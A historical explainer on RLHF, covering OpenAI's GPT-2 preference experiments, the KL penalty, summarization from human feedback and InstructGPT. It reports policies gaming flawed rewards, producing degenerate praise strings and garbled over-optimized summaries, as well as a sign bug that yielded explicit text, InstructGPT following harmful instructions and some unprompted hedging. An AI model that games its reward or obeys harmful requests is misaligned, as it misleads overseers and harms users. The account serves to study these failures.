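Language also mattered for the team's longer-term plans. In debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, a model helps people judge, so it has to be able to explain things to them. OpenAI wrote that debate and amplification deal with people's preferences and the reasoning behind them. Someone who prefers one transit plan to another may be overlooking the cost of the plan they prefer, and a model can only point this out if it can talk about the plan.

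Ziegler and colleagues also expected the work to make models more capable, and they gave three reasons:

- A model that only learns to imitate human text never practises on its own output. When it writes, each word becomes part of what it reads next, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything it saw in training. Reinforcement learning works on what the model itself writes, and can correct such mistakes.
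- Researchers already had automatic scores for text. BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, count how many words and phrases match a version written by a person. But others had found that training a model to raise a single score of this kind could make its writing worse.
- The goal of a conversation is hard to define without the person taking part in it. Conversations are also long, which gives an imitator more chances to go astray.

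The team therefore knew from the start that the same research would make language models more useful, which later critics held against it.

Language has proved to be a good choice. By 2026 people mostly used AI systems through conversation, where training on human judgements mattered most. But the hope of teaching a model not to lie ran into a problem immediately. A reward model learns what labelers reward, and the labelers in the GPT-2 experiments liked summaries that copied whole sentences, although the researchers did not think these were the best ones.

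### A safety reason for bigger models

The 2017 prototype had shown that learning from feedback was not enough if the model couldn't already write well. Radford's GPT-1, from 2018, was better but still too limited. Amodei told a journalist in 2019 that his team wanted a language model that people could interact with and give feedback on. This gave the safety researchers their own reason to make the models larger.

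Amodei put it more strongly years later, in the conversation among Anthropic's founders. "The whole reason for scaling these models up", he said, was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah added that Amodei's safety team worked on scaling partly because it thought forecasting AI trends would help people take the team, and safety, seriously, and Amodei agreed.

In an interview with Fortune (2023), Dario Amodei said the group that left OpenAI with him shared two beliefs. They thought models would keep getting better with more computing power, with almost no end to it. They also thought computing power alone would not give a model its values, so developers would need alignment work too.

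These recollections come from people who had since founded a rival company with a reputation for safety, and they may make the past look tidier than it was. Amodei's 2019 remark supports them, since he made it while still at OpenAI. But "the whole reason" is surely too strong. Radford had begun his work on language models outside the safety team, and his early results were reason enough for OpenAI to try a larger model. The safety motive seems to have added people, computing power and urgency to work already under way.

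To study how to align powerful language models, the team had to help create them. In 2023 Christiano wrote that the big argument that safety researchers had done harm was about this involvement in training language models, more than about RLHF itself.

### A hundred times too small

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and wrote that language models were unlikely to be ready for debate or amplification in full. Christiano expected them to be ready fairly soon. In 2023 he wrote that he had thought debate and splitting tasks would start to work "interestingly" with models the size of Curie, and that he was wrong about the size by a factor of about 100.

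Curie was a mid-sized GPT-3 model. Outsiders usually estimate that it had about 6.7 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the GPT-2 model. If Christiano was counting parameters, a factor of 100 means about 670 billion, nearly four times as many as the largest GPT-3. He may have meant computing power instead, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Later experiments fit his revised estimate. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced mostly weak summaries when it worked through books piece by piece. The first encouraging results with model debaters came only in 2024.

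Christiano concluded from this that the safety team could have left RLHF to others, who he thought were certain to develop it eventually, and spent those years on methods that work with smaller models. The main reason to develop RLHF early was to move on sooner to the methods meant to go beyond it, but most of that follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3. He found this the most compelling argument that his early work had made little difference.

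One part of the programme did not depend on model size. Irving and Askell had proposed using people in place of AI debaters, and by 2020 the experiments that followed had led Barnes and Christiano to the problem of obfuscated arguments, several years before models could debate well enough for the problem to arise.

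## What happened when GPT-2 was trained on human preferences?

In September 2019 Ziegler and colleagues reported training GPT-2 on human choices for four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical detail. In the other two, it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from Reddit. The training worked well for the two style tasks. On the summary tasks, the model mostly copied sentences from the source, and the labelers preferred these copies to summaries that people had written.

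The team broadly followed the 2017 method, with PPO as the learning algorithm. But the Atari agents had started from random behaviour, while GPT-2 could already write. Training could ruin that skill as well as improve it, so the team's main addition to the method was a KL penalty to protect it.

### Choosing the best of four

The labelers worked for Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They read a passage and four possible continuations or summaries, then picked the best. Because reading the passage took time, the researchers offered four options instead of two to get more information from each reading. In the style tasks, the model read 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. In the summary tasks, it read up to 500 tokens and wrote up to 75.

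The labelers' instructions were short. For the happy continuations, they had to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative whatever its mood. A good summary had to state the important points accurately, make sense on its own and include nothing that wasn't in the text. The researchers also supplied about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves.

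Scale AI taught each task to a few trusted labelers and kept the questions on which several of them agreed. It mixed these test questions in with the real ones it sent to freelancers, and dropped freelancers who did badly on the test questions.

In an earlier version, labelers rated each text from 1 to 10. As in 2017, scores were less consistent than comparisons. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

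### A reward model made from GPT-2

Judging text requires understanding language, so the researchers built the reward model from GPT-2. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which examined OpenAI's published code, the network reads the passage and the answer together and outputs a number at every token, but the program uses only the last number.

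Let r₀, r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the reward model's scores for the four options, and b the option that the labeler picked. The loss is

loss = −log [exp(r_b) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))]

The fraction is the predicted probability that the labeler picks option b. With only two options, it is the Bradley-Terry formula that the 2017 method used.

With scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the predicted probabilities are 46, 28, 17 and 10 per cent. If the labeler picks the top-scoring option, the loss is 0.79. If the labeler picks the lowest-scoring one, the loss is 2.29, and training makes a larger correction, raising that option's score and lowering the other three.

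The researchers trained the reward model on each label only once so that it would not memorise a small set of answers. They then rescaled its output so that GPT-2's own answers had an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The team also tried using one network as both reward model and policy. This would have saved computation, and they hoped it would help keep the reward model strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. It failed because the reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy trained on 2 million answers. The shared network could not do well at both jobs without memorising the labels, so the team used two separate networks.

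### The KL penalty

The policy didn't train on the reward model's score alone. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the passage, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training, and ρ is the original model, which stays fixed. β sets the strength of the penalty, and the logarithm is natural. If π and ρ give an answer the same probability, the penalty is zero. If π makes the answer 20 times more likely than ρ does, the penalty is β × log 20, or about 3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models. Natasha Jaques and colleagues had earlier used the same idea for music and dialogue.

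The researchers gave three reasons for the penalty. It rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied. It keeps the policy's text close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. It was also part of the goal in the style tasks, where labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Two training runs with the same β could end up at different distances from the original model, so for the style tasks the researchers chose a distance and let the program adjust β. It changed β by at most 2 per cent at a time, raising it when the policy had moved too far and lowering it when the policy was too close. The Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym adjust their penalty in much the same way. The target for happy continuations was a KL divergence of 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Over 24 tokens, this means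 that a typical token the policy wrote was about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the original model. For summaries, the researchers kept β fixed at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

### The best policy under the penalty

A simple formula gives the policy that gets the highest average R:

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the original model towards answers with high rewards.

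Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The original model writes A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. A has a reward of 0, B a reward of 1, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Original probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.45 |

The products add up to Z = 1.639, and dividing each one by Z gives the last column. The best policy still writes the worse answer more than half the time. Its average reward is 0.45 and its average penalty is 0.20, so R is about 0.25. A policy that always wrote B would get the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15, so its R would be −0.15. The original model has no penalty and an average reward of 0.1, so its R is 0.1.

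To see why no policy can do better, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the definition of R. For any policy π, the average of R comes to

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second subtracts β times the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. In the example, β log Z is 0.5 × log 1.639, or 0.25, which matches the figure above.

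The result depends heavily on β. If β were 2, the best policy would write B only about 15 per cent of the time, and if it were 0.1, it would do so more than 99.9 per cent of the time. At 0.1, the value used for news summaries, an answer that started out a million times less likely than another needs only 1.4 more points of reward to become equally likely. A high enough score from the reward model can therefore outweigh the penalty for a strange answer.

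To find out how close PPO came to the best policy, the researchers used a reward they could calculate exactly. They trained a classifier on Amazon product reviews to recognise positive ones, and used its score as the reward for a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They estimated the best possible result by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them with the formula. After 2 million practice continuations, as many as the main experiments used, the policy was still well short of the best. Longer training closed most of the gap.

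In a second test with the same classifier, a program stood in for the labeler and always picked the continuation the classifier scored highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) later used the formula to derive a simpler method. Solving for the reward gives β log(π*/ρ) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given passage. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In experiments on the same kinds of task as OpenAI's, the method controlled sentiment better than RLHF with PPO and did as well or better on summaries.

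### Writing without the penalty

The researchers also trained a policy on the classifier's score with no penalty. Three of the test passages were about a woman's love for someone, a character mocking someone's clothes, and whether a man might have missed the plane that exploded. The policy continued all three with the same string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this kind of output as 99.97 per cent likely to be positive.

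Adding an entropy bonus made the strings vary a little more, but they were still nonsense, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The classifier had learned to tell good reviews from bad ones, but its training hadn't taught it how to score text that nobody would write. The KL penalty prevents this because the original model gives such a string an extremely low probability.

### Does the penalty still work?

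Reward minus a KL penalty is still the usual objective in RLHF, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty only limits how far the policy can go in optimizing a faulty reward and doesn't improve the reward itself.

The KL penalty, which penalises distance from the original model, also slows training, and some developers have dropped it for tasks where a program can check the answer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tried to replace it in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argued that a policy that exploits a faulty reward often sits on a narrow peak, where a small change to the network makes the reward collapse, so they penalised steep slopes in the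 reward instead. This worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments, including one on summaries of Reddit posts. Their theory doesn't strictly cover language models, and they did not show that the method stops a policy from exploiting rewards that are wrong over a wide area.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raised a concern about more advanced agents. The original model is a predictor, and a sensible predictor gives some probability to behaviour it has never seen. This limits the penalty for that behaviour, so enough reward can outweigh it. They proved versions of this result mathematically. They thought current systems were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but found some evidence of the problem when they fine-tuned a language model.

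### Happier and more vivid prose

For the final tests of style, labelers judged continuations of 1,024 passages, with three labelers for each passage and a majority vote. The table shows how often they preferred a model trained on 5,000 human choices, all of them collected before training:

| Compared with | Happy continuations | Vivid continuations |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 88% | 86% |
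| A model trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| A model trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| A model trained on 5,000 choices collected during training | 50% | 48% |

Five thousand choices were enough, and four times as many made almost no difference.

In one passage, three worried people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. The original model continued with ordinary dialogue, such as an offer of help. The model trained on human choices wrote that the constable smiled at them and "waved them in, his eyes twinkling". The model trained on the classifier sometimes sounded like a customer review, and in one scene it had someone say "I love this whole room".

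The same company supplied the labelers whose choices trained the models and the labelers who judged the final versions. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous". The judgments showed that the models had learned the labelers' preferences, but not that those preferences matched what the researchers wanted. This didn't matter much for style, because a reader can easily check whether a sentence is cheerful.

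Hugging Face rebuilt the style experiments in 2023 from the code published with the smaller model. Some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted by then, so Hugging Face's engineers used similar datasets. The old code ran only on one type of machine, rented from Amazon. The rebuilt version learned at almost exactly the same rate as the original, which makes the style results better established than most from this period.

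### A model that copies

Summarization needed far more data, and the main models trained on 60,000 labels that Scale AI collected during training. The researchers compared these models with several alternatives. One, the supervised model, was GPT-2 trained to imitate the human-written summaries in the datasets. Another started from the supervised model and then trained on 60,000 human labels. The simplest copied the first three sentences of the text.

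The table shows how often labelers preferred the main model:

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 96% | 91% |
| The supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| The supervised model with human labels | 80% | 74% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

The model therefore beat human writers by a huge margin but lost to a rule that any programmer could write in a minute. Checking where its sentences came from explained both results:

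| Summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Main model | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised model with human labels | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Written by people | 1% | 3% | not checked | not checked |

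The researchers judged accuracy themselves, counting a summary as accurate only if the source text supported everything in it. The models that wrote their own sentences often swapped names or merged sentences into false statements. The main model rarely made false statements because it mostly copied from the source text, which nobody had designed it to do.

The fine-tuned model copied selectively. Its summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words 28 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 per cent of the time when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "so". For news articles, the share fell from 78 per cent to 1.4 per cent when the article opened with a short label and a colon. Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers". They could not attribute this skill to the reward model, because the original model had also skipped such openings.

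ROUGE, the automatic score for summaries, ranked the models differently than the labelers did. The supervised model scored higher than the main model on both datasets, although labelers had preferred the main model 97 per cent of the time on Reddit. The supervised model with human labels had the highest ROUGE scores of all the trained models. If the team had relied on ROUGE alone, it would have chosen a model that made false statements in at least a third of its summaries.

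### Why the labelers preferred copies

The researchers offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labelers to mark down false information but had said nothing against copying. The original model occasionally copied, and because those summaries were accurate, labelers chose them and training made copying more common.

But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to human summaries. The researchers found that the human summaries were generally accurate and captured the overall message better, though some were poor. Reddit users write their own, and one fan's long post about a singer ended with the summary "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The researchers concluded that labelers wanted to work quickly and used a shortcut, which OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it". Labelers can see in seconds whether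 a sentence appears in the text, but judging whether a paraphrase is fair takes much longer. The shortcut would also explain why the first three sentences of the text beat the main model's summaries, which weren't entirely copied.

The researchers measured how often two people picked the same option out of four. They used 100 questions for each task, all about text from the original model:

| Who judged | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
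|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The researchers had designed the tasks and were trying to be consistent, but they still disagreed with one another almost 40 per cent of the time. The labelers' choices were better than chance but much noisier than the researchers'.

On happy continuations, labelers agreed with the researchers slightly more often than with one another, as one would expect if both groups were applying the same standard and the labelers were less careful. On summaries, labelers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, which suggests they had a standard of their own, possibly a preference for copying. The margins of error are about 2 points for pairs of labelers and 5 points for pairs that include a researcher, so the table supports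 this interpretation but doesn't prove it.

Collecting more labels won't help if labelers share a shortcut, just as it wouldn't have helped with the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Scale AI's quality checks may not have helped either, since they tested freelancers against answers on which trusted labelers agreed. The researchers could see in a video that the hand wasn't grasping the object, but they learned only after training that labelers hadn't been judging the summaries as intended.

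### Labels that arrive during training

For summaries, the team collected labels during training, as in 2017. The program requested labels fastest at the beginning and collected three-quarters of the labels gathered during training by the halfway point. If labels fell behind schedule, training paused. The program trained the reward model before policy training began and retrained it 19 more times, each time starting from the original GPT-2.

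Labelers preferred the online model to an offline one in 64 per cent of cases on Reddit and 65 per cent on news. The offline model's 60,000 labels were all for summaries written by the original model. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that online collection was necessary for the best results. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because each model came from a single training run and results varied a lot between runs. On Reddit, for example, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time. The researchers thought the difference between online and offline ROUGE scores might be mostly noise.

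The team was more certain about the drawbacks of collecting labels online, while the policy was training. Label collection, reward model training and policy training all ran at once, so a bug in any of them broke the whole system, and it was hard to test one part alone. Scale AI had to return labels within about 30 minutes, which left little time for checking them. By the time it identified a bad labeler, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model, and the team often noticed a fall in quality only after training had ended. The hidden test questions also became easier to spot as the policy changed, because they still came from the original model. The style experiments used the same rushed system even when their labels were collected offline, because the team had expected to need online data everywhere.

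The researchers planned to collect data in batches instead. They would gather labels on the original model's answers, train a reward model on them, keep it fixed while the policy trained, and then gather labels on the new policy's answers. Because labeling would happen only between rounds of training, each batch could take as long as necessary.

The researchers also wanted to ask labelers clearer questions. If one summary leaves out a main point and another gets a name wrong, a labeler who has to pick the better one must decide which fault matters more. Honest labelers disagree about this, so it is hard to tell a careless labeler from one with different priorities. The researchers suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that each has found a real one. *Learning to summarize with human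 feedback* reports OpenAI's next project on summaries, in which a small group of contractors compared two summaries at a time.

### The night the sign flipped

A code reorganisation introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained to get the lowest scores instead of the highest. A mistake like this usually produces gibberish, which is easy to notice, but this bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty.

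OpenAI never published the details, but *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a plausible account in which the error occurred in two places. If only the total had changed sign, the policy would have trained on

−r + β × log(π/ρ)

and would have earned reward for writing text that GPT-2 found unlikely. If the penalty had already changed sign before it went into the total, the two reversals cancelled out and left

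−r − β × log(π/ρ)

The penalty then worked normally, and the best policy was the original GPT-2 with its outputs shifted towards the lowest-reward text. The script's explanation, one deleted minus sign, is a guess.

The labelers had been instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so it had very low rewards. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when continuing an innocent passage. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

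The KL penalty kept the text fluent throughout, but it did not ensure that the content was what people wanted. Labelers may well have noticed the problem before the researchers did, but they could only give the text low ratings, which the bug turned into rewards. The researchers suggested letting any labeler stop a training run, much as workers in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line when they see a fault.

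## How did the research become the method behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT?

The GPT-2 experiments showed that RLHF worked on text, and that hurried labelers could teach a model to copy. Some time after the paper appeared, Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over his team. The team next returned to summarising Reddit posts, but changed how it worked with labelers. OpenAI then used the improved method to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and later to turn a successor of GPT-3 into ChatGPT.

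### A second attempt at summaries

In 2019 the labelers had judged summaries by a different standard from the researchers'. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to close that gap. They compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few labelers before writing instructions for a larger group. In paid training, new labelers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. They answered questions in a shared chat room, sometimes held video calls about disagreements, and dismissed the labelers who did worst.

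Labelers also had to think more about each judgement. Before reading the post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice once a reader knows the story. They then read the post and rated on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better. These steps probably made it harder to pick a summary just because its sentences appeared in the post.

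The team also collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended, and retrained the reward model each time on all the labels so far.

On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. Random choices would agree half the time. The gap found in 2019, when researchers agreed with one another far more often than with labelers, had disappeared.

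The labels were still noisy. A majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for one labeler, but the team usually bought a single label per comparison to afford more comparisons. Discarding the answers of less reliable labelers did not improve the reward model.

The researchers stopped training on news articles because labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the summary that came with it. When the researchers checked these judgments, they generally agreed. Simple copying did badly on Reddit posts. From a collection of about three million posts, the team kept 123,169, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the poster. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships.

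The models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, up from 774 million in 2019. Each policy began as a supervised model trained to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, and the KL penalty measured how far the policy had moved from that model. The final reward models were trained on about 65,000 comparisons.

Labelers preferred the small model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred summaries from the larger of the two models trained on human feedback about 70 per cent of the time, or about 65 per cent after the researchers allowed for their greater length. Labelers gave 45 per cent of that model's summaries the top mark, 7 out of 7, compared with 23 per cent of the Reddit users' summaries.

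The results on news are more impressive than those on Reddit posts, because a Reddit user's summary is a low standard. Without any training on news, the larger model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it wrote summaries about half as long.

The human feedback took thousands of hours of labeling, so the researchers could not also collect an equal amount of high-quality example summaries. This weakens the comparison with supervised models, because it is unknown how much of the gain such examples would have produced. Reinforcement learning on the larger model also took the equivalent of about 320 days of computing on a single graphics chip.

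### Pushing the reward model too hard

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimize a policy for reward. They trained policies with different KL penalties against an earlier version of their reward model, so that some drifted further from the supervised model than others.

Labelers judged that policies wrote better summaries after drifting a little from their starting point. Beyond a certain point, the reward model's predicted scores kept rising while the labelers' ratings fell. In the policies that drifted furthest, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

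The researchers published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model. The summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so a typical token was at least 180 times as likely under this policy as under the original. The 2019 target for happy continuations corresponded to a factor of about 1.5. One Reddit user had written that a colleague's replacement spent all day watching Netflix. The policy's summary began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a wish to learn gymnastics had much the same form, with similar misspellings and a plea for help at the end, but they still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

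The reward model was good at judging ordinary summaries. The researchers asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, and the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83 per cent of the time, while other people preferred it 84 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the correct version higher 97 per cent of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the new version higher only 63 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76 per cent of the time.

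ROUGE, the automatic score based on matching words, did worse. It agreed with labelers about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained on human feedback. When the researchers optimised ROUGE directly, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they optimised a reward model. Later researchers measured how the decline after such a peak depends on the size of the reward model and the amount of training.

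### Turning GPT-3 into a product

Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that work on the summarisation paper refined the method until it "seemed to be production-ready". Some members of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe, one of the paper's authors, came to lead this work, which became a separate team.

The product was an interface (API) through which customers sent text to GPT-3 and paid for its output. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, where an instruction is often followed by something other than an answer. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more ideas for stories. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike said that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might reply with similar requests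 about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because a list of such requests is plausible text for a web page.

Customers who knew that GPT-3 continued text wrote prompts for it to continue, so there were few real instructions to learn from. OpenAI asked labelers to write some, and trained its first instruction-following model only on their example answers. It released this model on the API as a test version in January 2021. People who tried it on OpenAI's website saw a notice that their prompts might be used for training, and these prompts supplied most of the training material for later models.

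Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the resulting models, called InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Lowe and Leike led the project jointly. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), InstructGPT became the default on the API in January 2022, the first time the company had used its alignment research in its product.

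### The three stages of InstructGPT

About 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, produced the training data. Each had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content and how often their rankings of answers matched the researchers'. The table shows the number of training prompts at each stage.

| Stage | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | What the labelers supplied |
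|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitation | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| 2. Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In stage 1, GPT-3 trained to imitate the example answers. This produced a supervised model that could already follow many instructions.

In stage 2, a model wrote several answers to each prompt and a labeler ranked them from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because four answers contain six pairs and nine contain 36. For each pair, the reward model predicts with the Bradley-Terry formula how likely the higher-ranked answer was to win. The loss is the average over all the pairs. Suppose a labeler ranks four answers A, B, C and D, in that order, and the reward model scores them 1.5, 0.5, 1.0 and −0.5:

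| Pair | Difference in score | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| A beats C | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| A beats D | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| B beats C | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 |
| B beats D | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| C beats D | 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 |

The average loss is 0.40. The reward model ranks only B and C in the wrong order, and that pair accounts for two-fifths of the total loss, so the update mostly raises B's score and lowers C's. When the researchers mixed pairs from different prompts together, the reward model trained on each answer several times and memorised the data. They solved this by handling all the pairs from one prompt together, which also meant the model had to process each answer only once.

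In stage 3, the supervised model trained with PPO against the reward model, with a KL penalty as before. Training on customers' prompts made the model worse at some standard tests, so the researchers added a term that kept it practising on ordinary text:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + w × average of log π(z)

Here x is a prompt, y the policy's answer, r the reward, π the policy and π₀ the supervised model. The last term, which is new, rewards the policy for still giving a high probability to z, a passage of the kind of text GPT-3 was first trained on. The term's weight is w.

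The researchers trained versions of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. All three used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable. Most of the rankings were of answers from supervised models, so repeating the cycle of labeling and training was less important than it had been in the Atari experiments.

### What labelers thought of the answers

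Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. They still preferred it 71 per cent of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt that encouraged it to follow instructions.

Customers had written most of these test prompts for instruction-following models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But labelers also preferred InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A separate group of labelers, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT about as often.

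Most of the improvement in following instructions did not require reinforcement learning. Adding an introductory prompt helped GPT-3 a good deal, and training it to imitate human-written answers helped more. But the final model with 175 billion parameters still beat the supervised one about 73 per cent of the time. Christiano later gave a more cautious estimate of the gain from RLHF, based on two models that OpenAI sold through its API. In a reply to a comment on his 2023 post, he wrote that one had only supervised tuning and its successor had RLHF, and that he thought the difference was modest.

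Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks written as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five. Academic tasks are mostly ones a program can mark, such as classifying text or answering factual questions. Such tasks made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while more than half were for open-ended writing or ideas.

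Turning GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one unit is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Training GPT-3 itself had taken 3,640, so the extra training added less than 2 per cent. The researchers concluded that, at least for its customers' requests, OpenAI would at the time gain more by spending money on alignment than on bigger models. This made the method attractive even to people who cared only about sales.

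### Truthfulness, toxicity and benchmark scores

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Made-up facts when the answer should use only the supplied text | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | True and informative about twice as often |
| Toxic answers when asked to be respectful | About 25% fewer |
| Toxic answers with no such request | About the same |
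| Toxic answers when asked to be toxic | Many more |
| Stereotypes about gender and other groups | No improvement |
| Some tests of reading and translation | Worse |

The gain in truthfulness is the least certain. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they described the improvements as small. The smallest model, which labelers rated highly, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

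In toxicity tests, InstructGPT followed the user's instructions, whether to be polite or to be offensive. This reflected its training, when labelers were told to put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request might be harmful. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers thought that following even harmful instructions was perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

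OpenAI's researchers called the drop in scores on standard tests an "alignment tax", the kind of drawback that Christiano had feared would tempt developers to skip alignment. Adding training on ordinary text reduced the drop on every test and raised one score above GPT-3's. InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests and on translation from French. Raising the KL penalty worked less well, since it lowered the reward sharply without restoring the scores.

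InstructGPT also learned some unintended habits. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote a paragraph on why this could not be predicted. The researchers suspected this was because they had told labelers to reward humility about what is known. When a question rested on a false premise, such as why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model sometimes accepted the premise. The training data contained few such questions.

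### Whose preferences?

Answering paying customers' requests raised many more moral questions than summarizing Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues described the people whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. The labelers mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labeling instructions and settled doubtful cases. Customers chose the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI picked those customers from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts.

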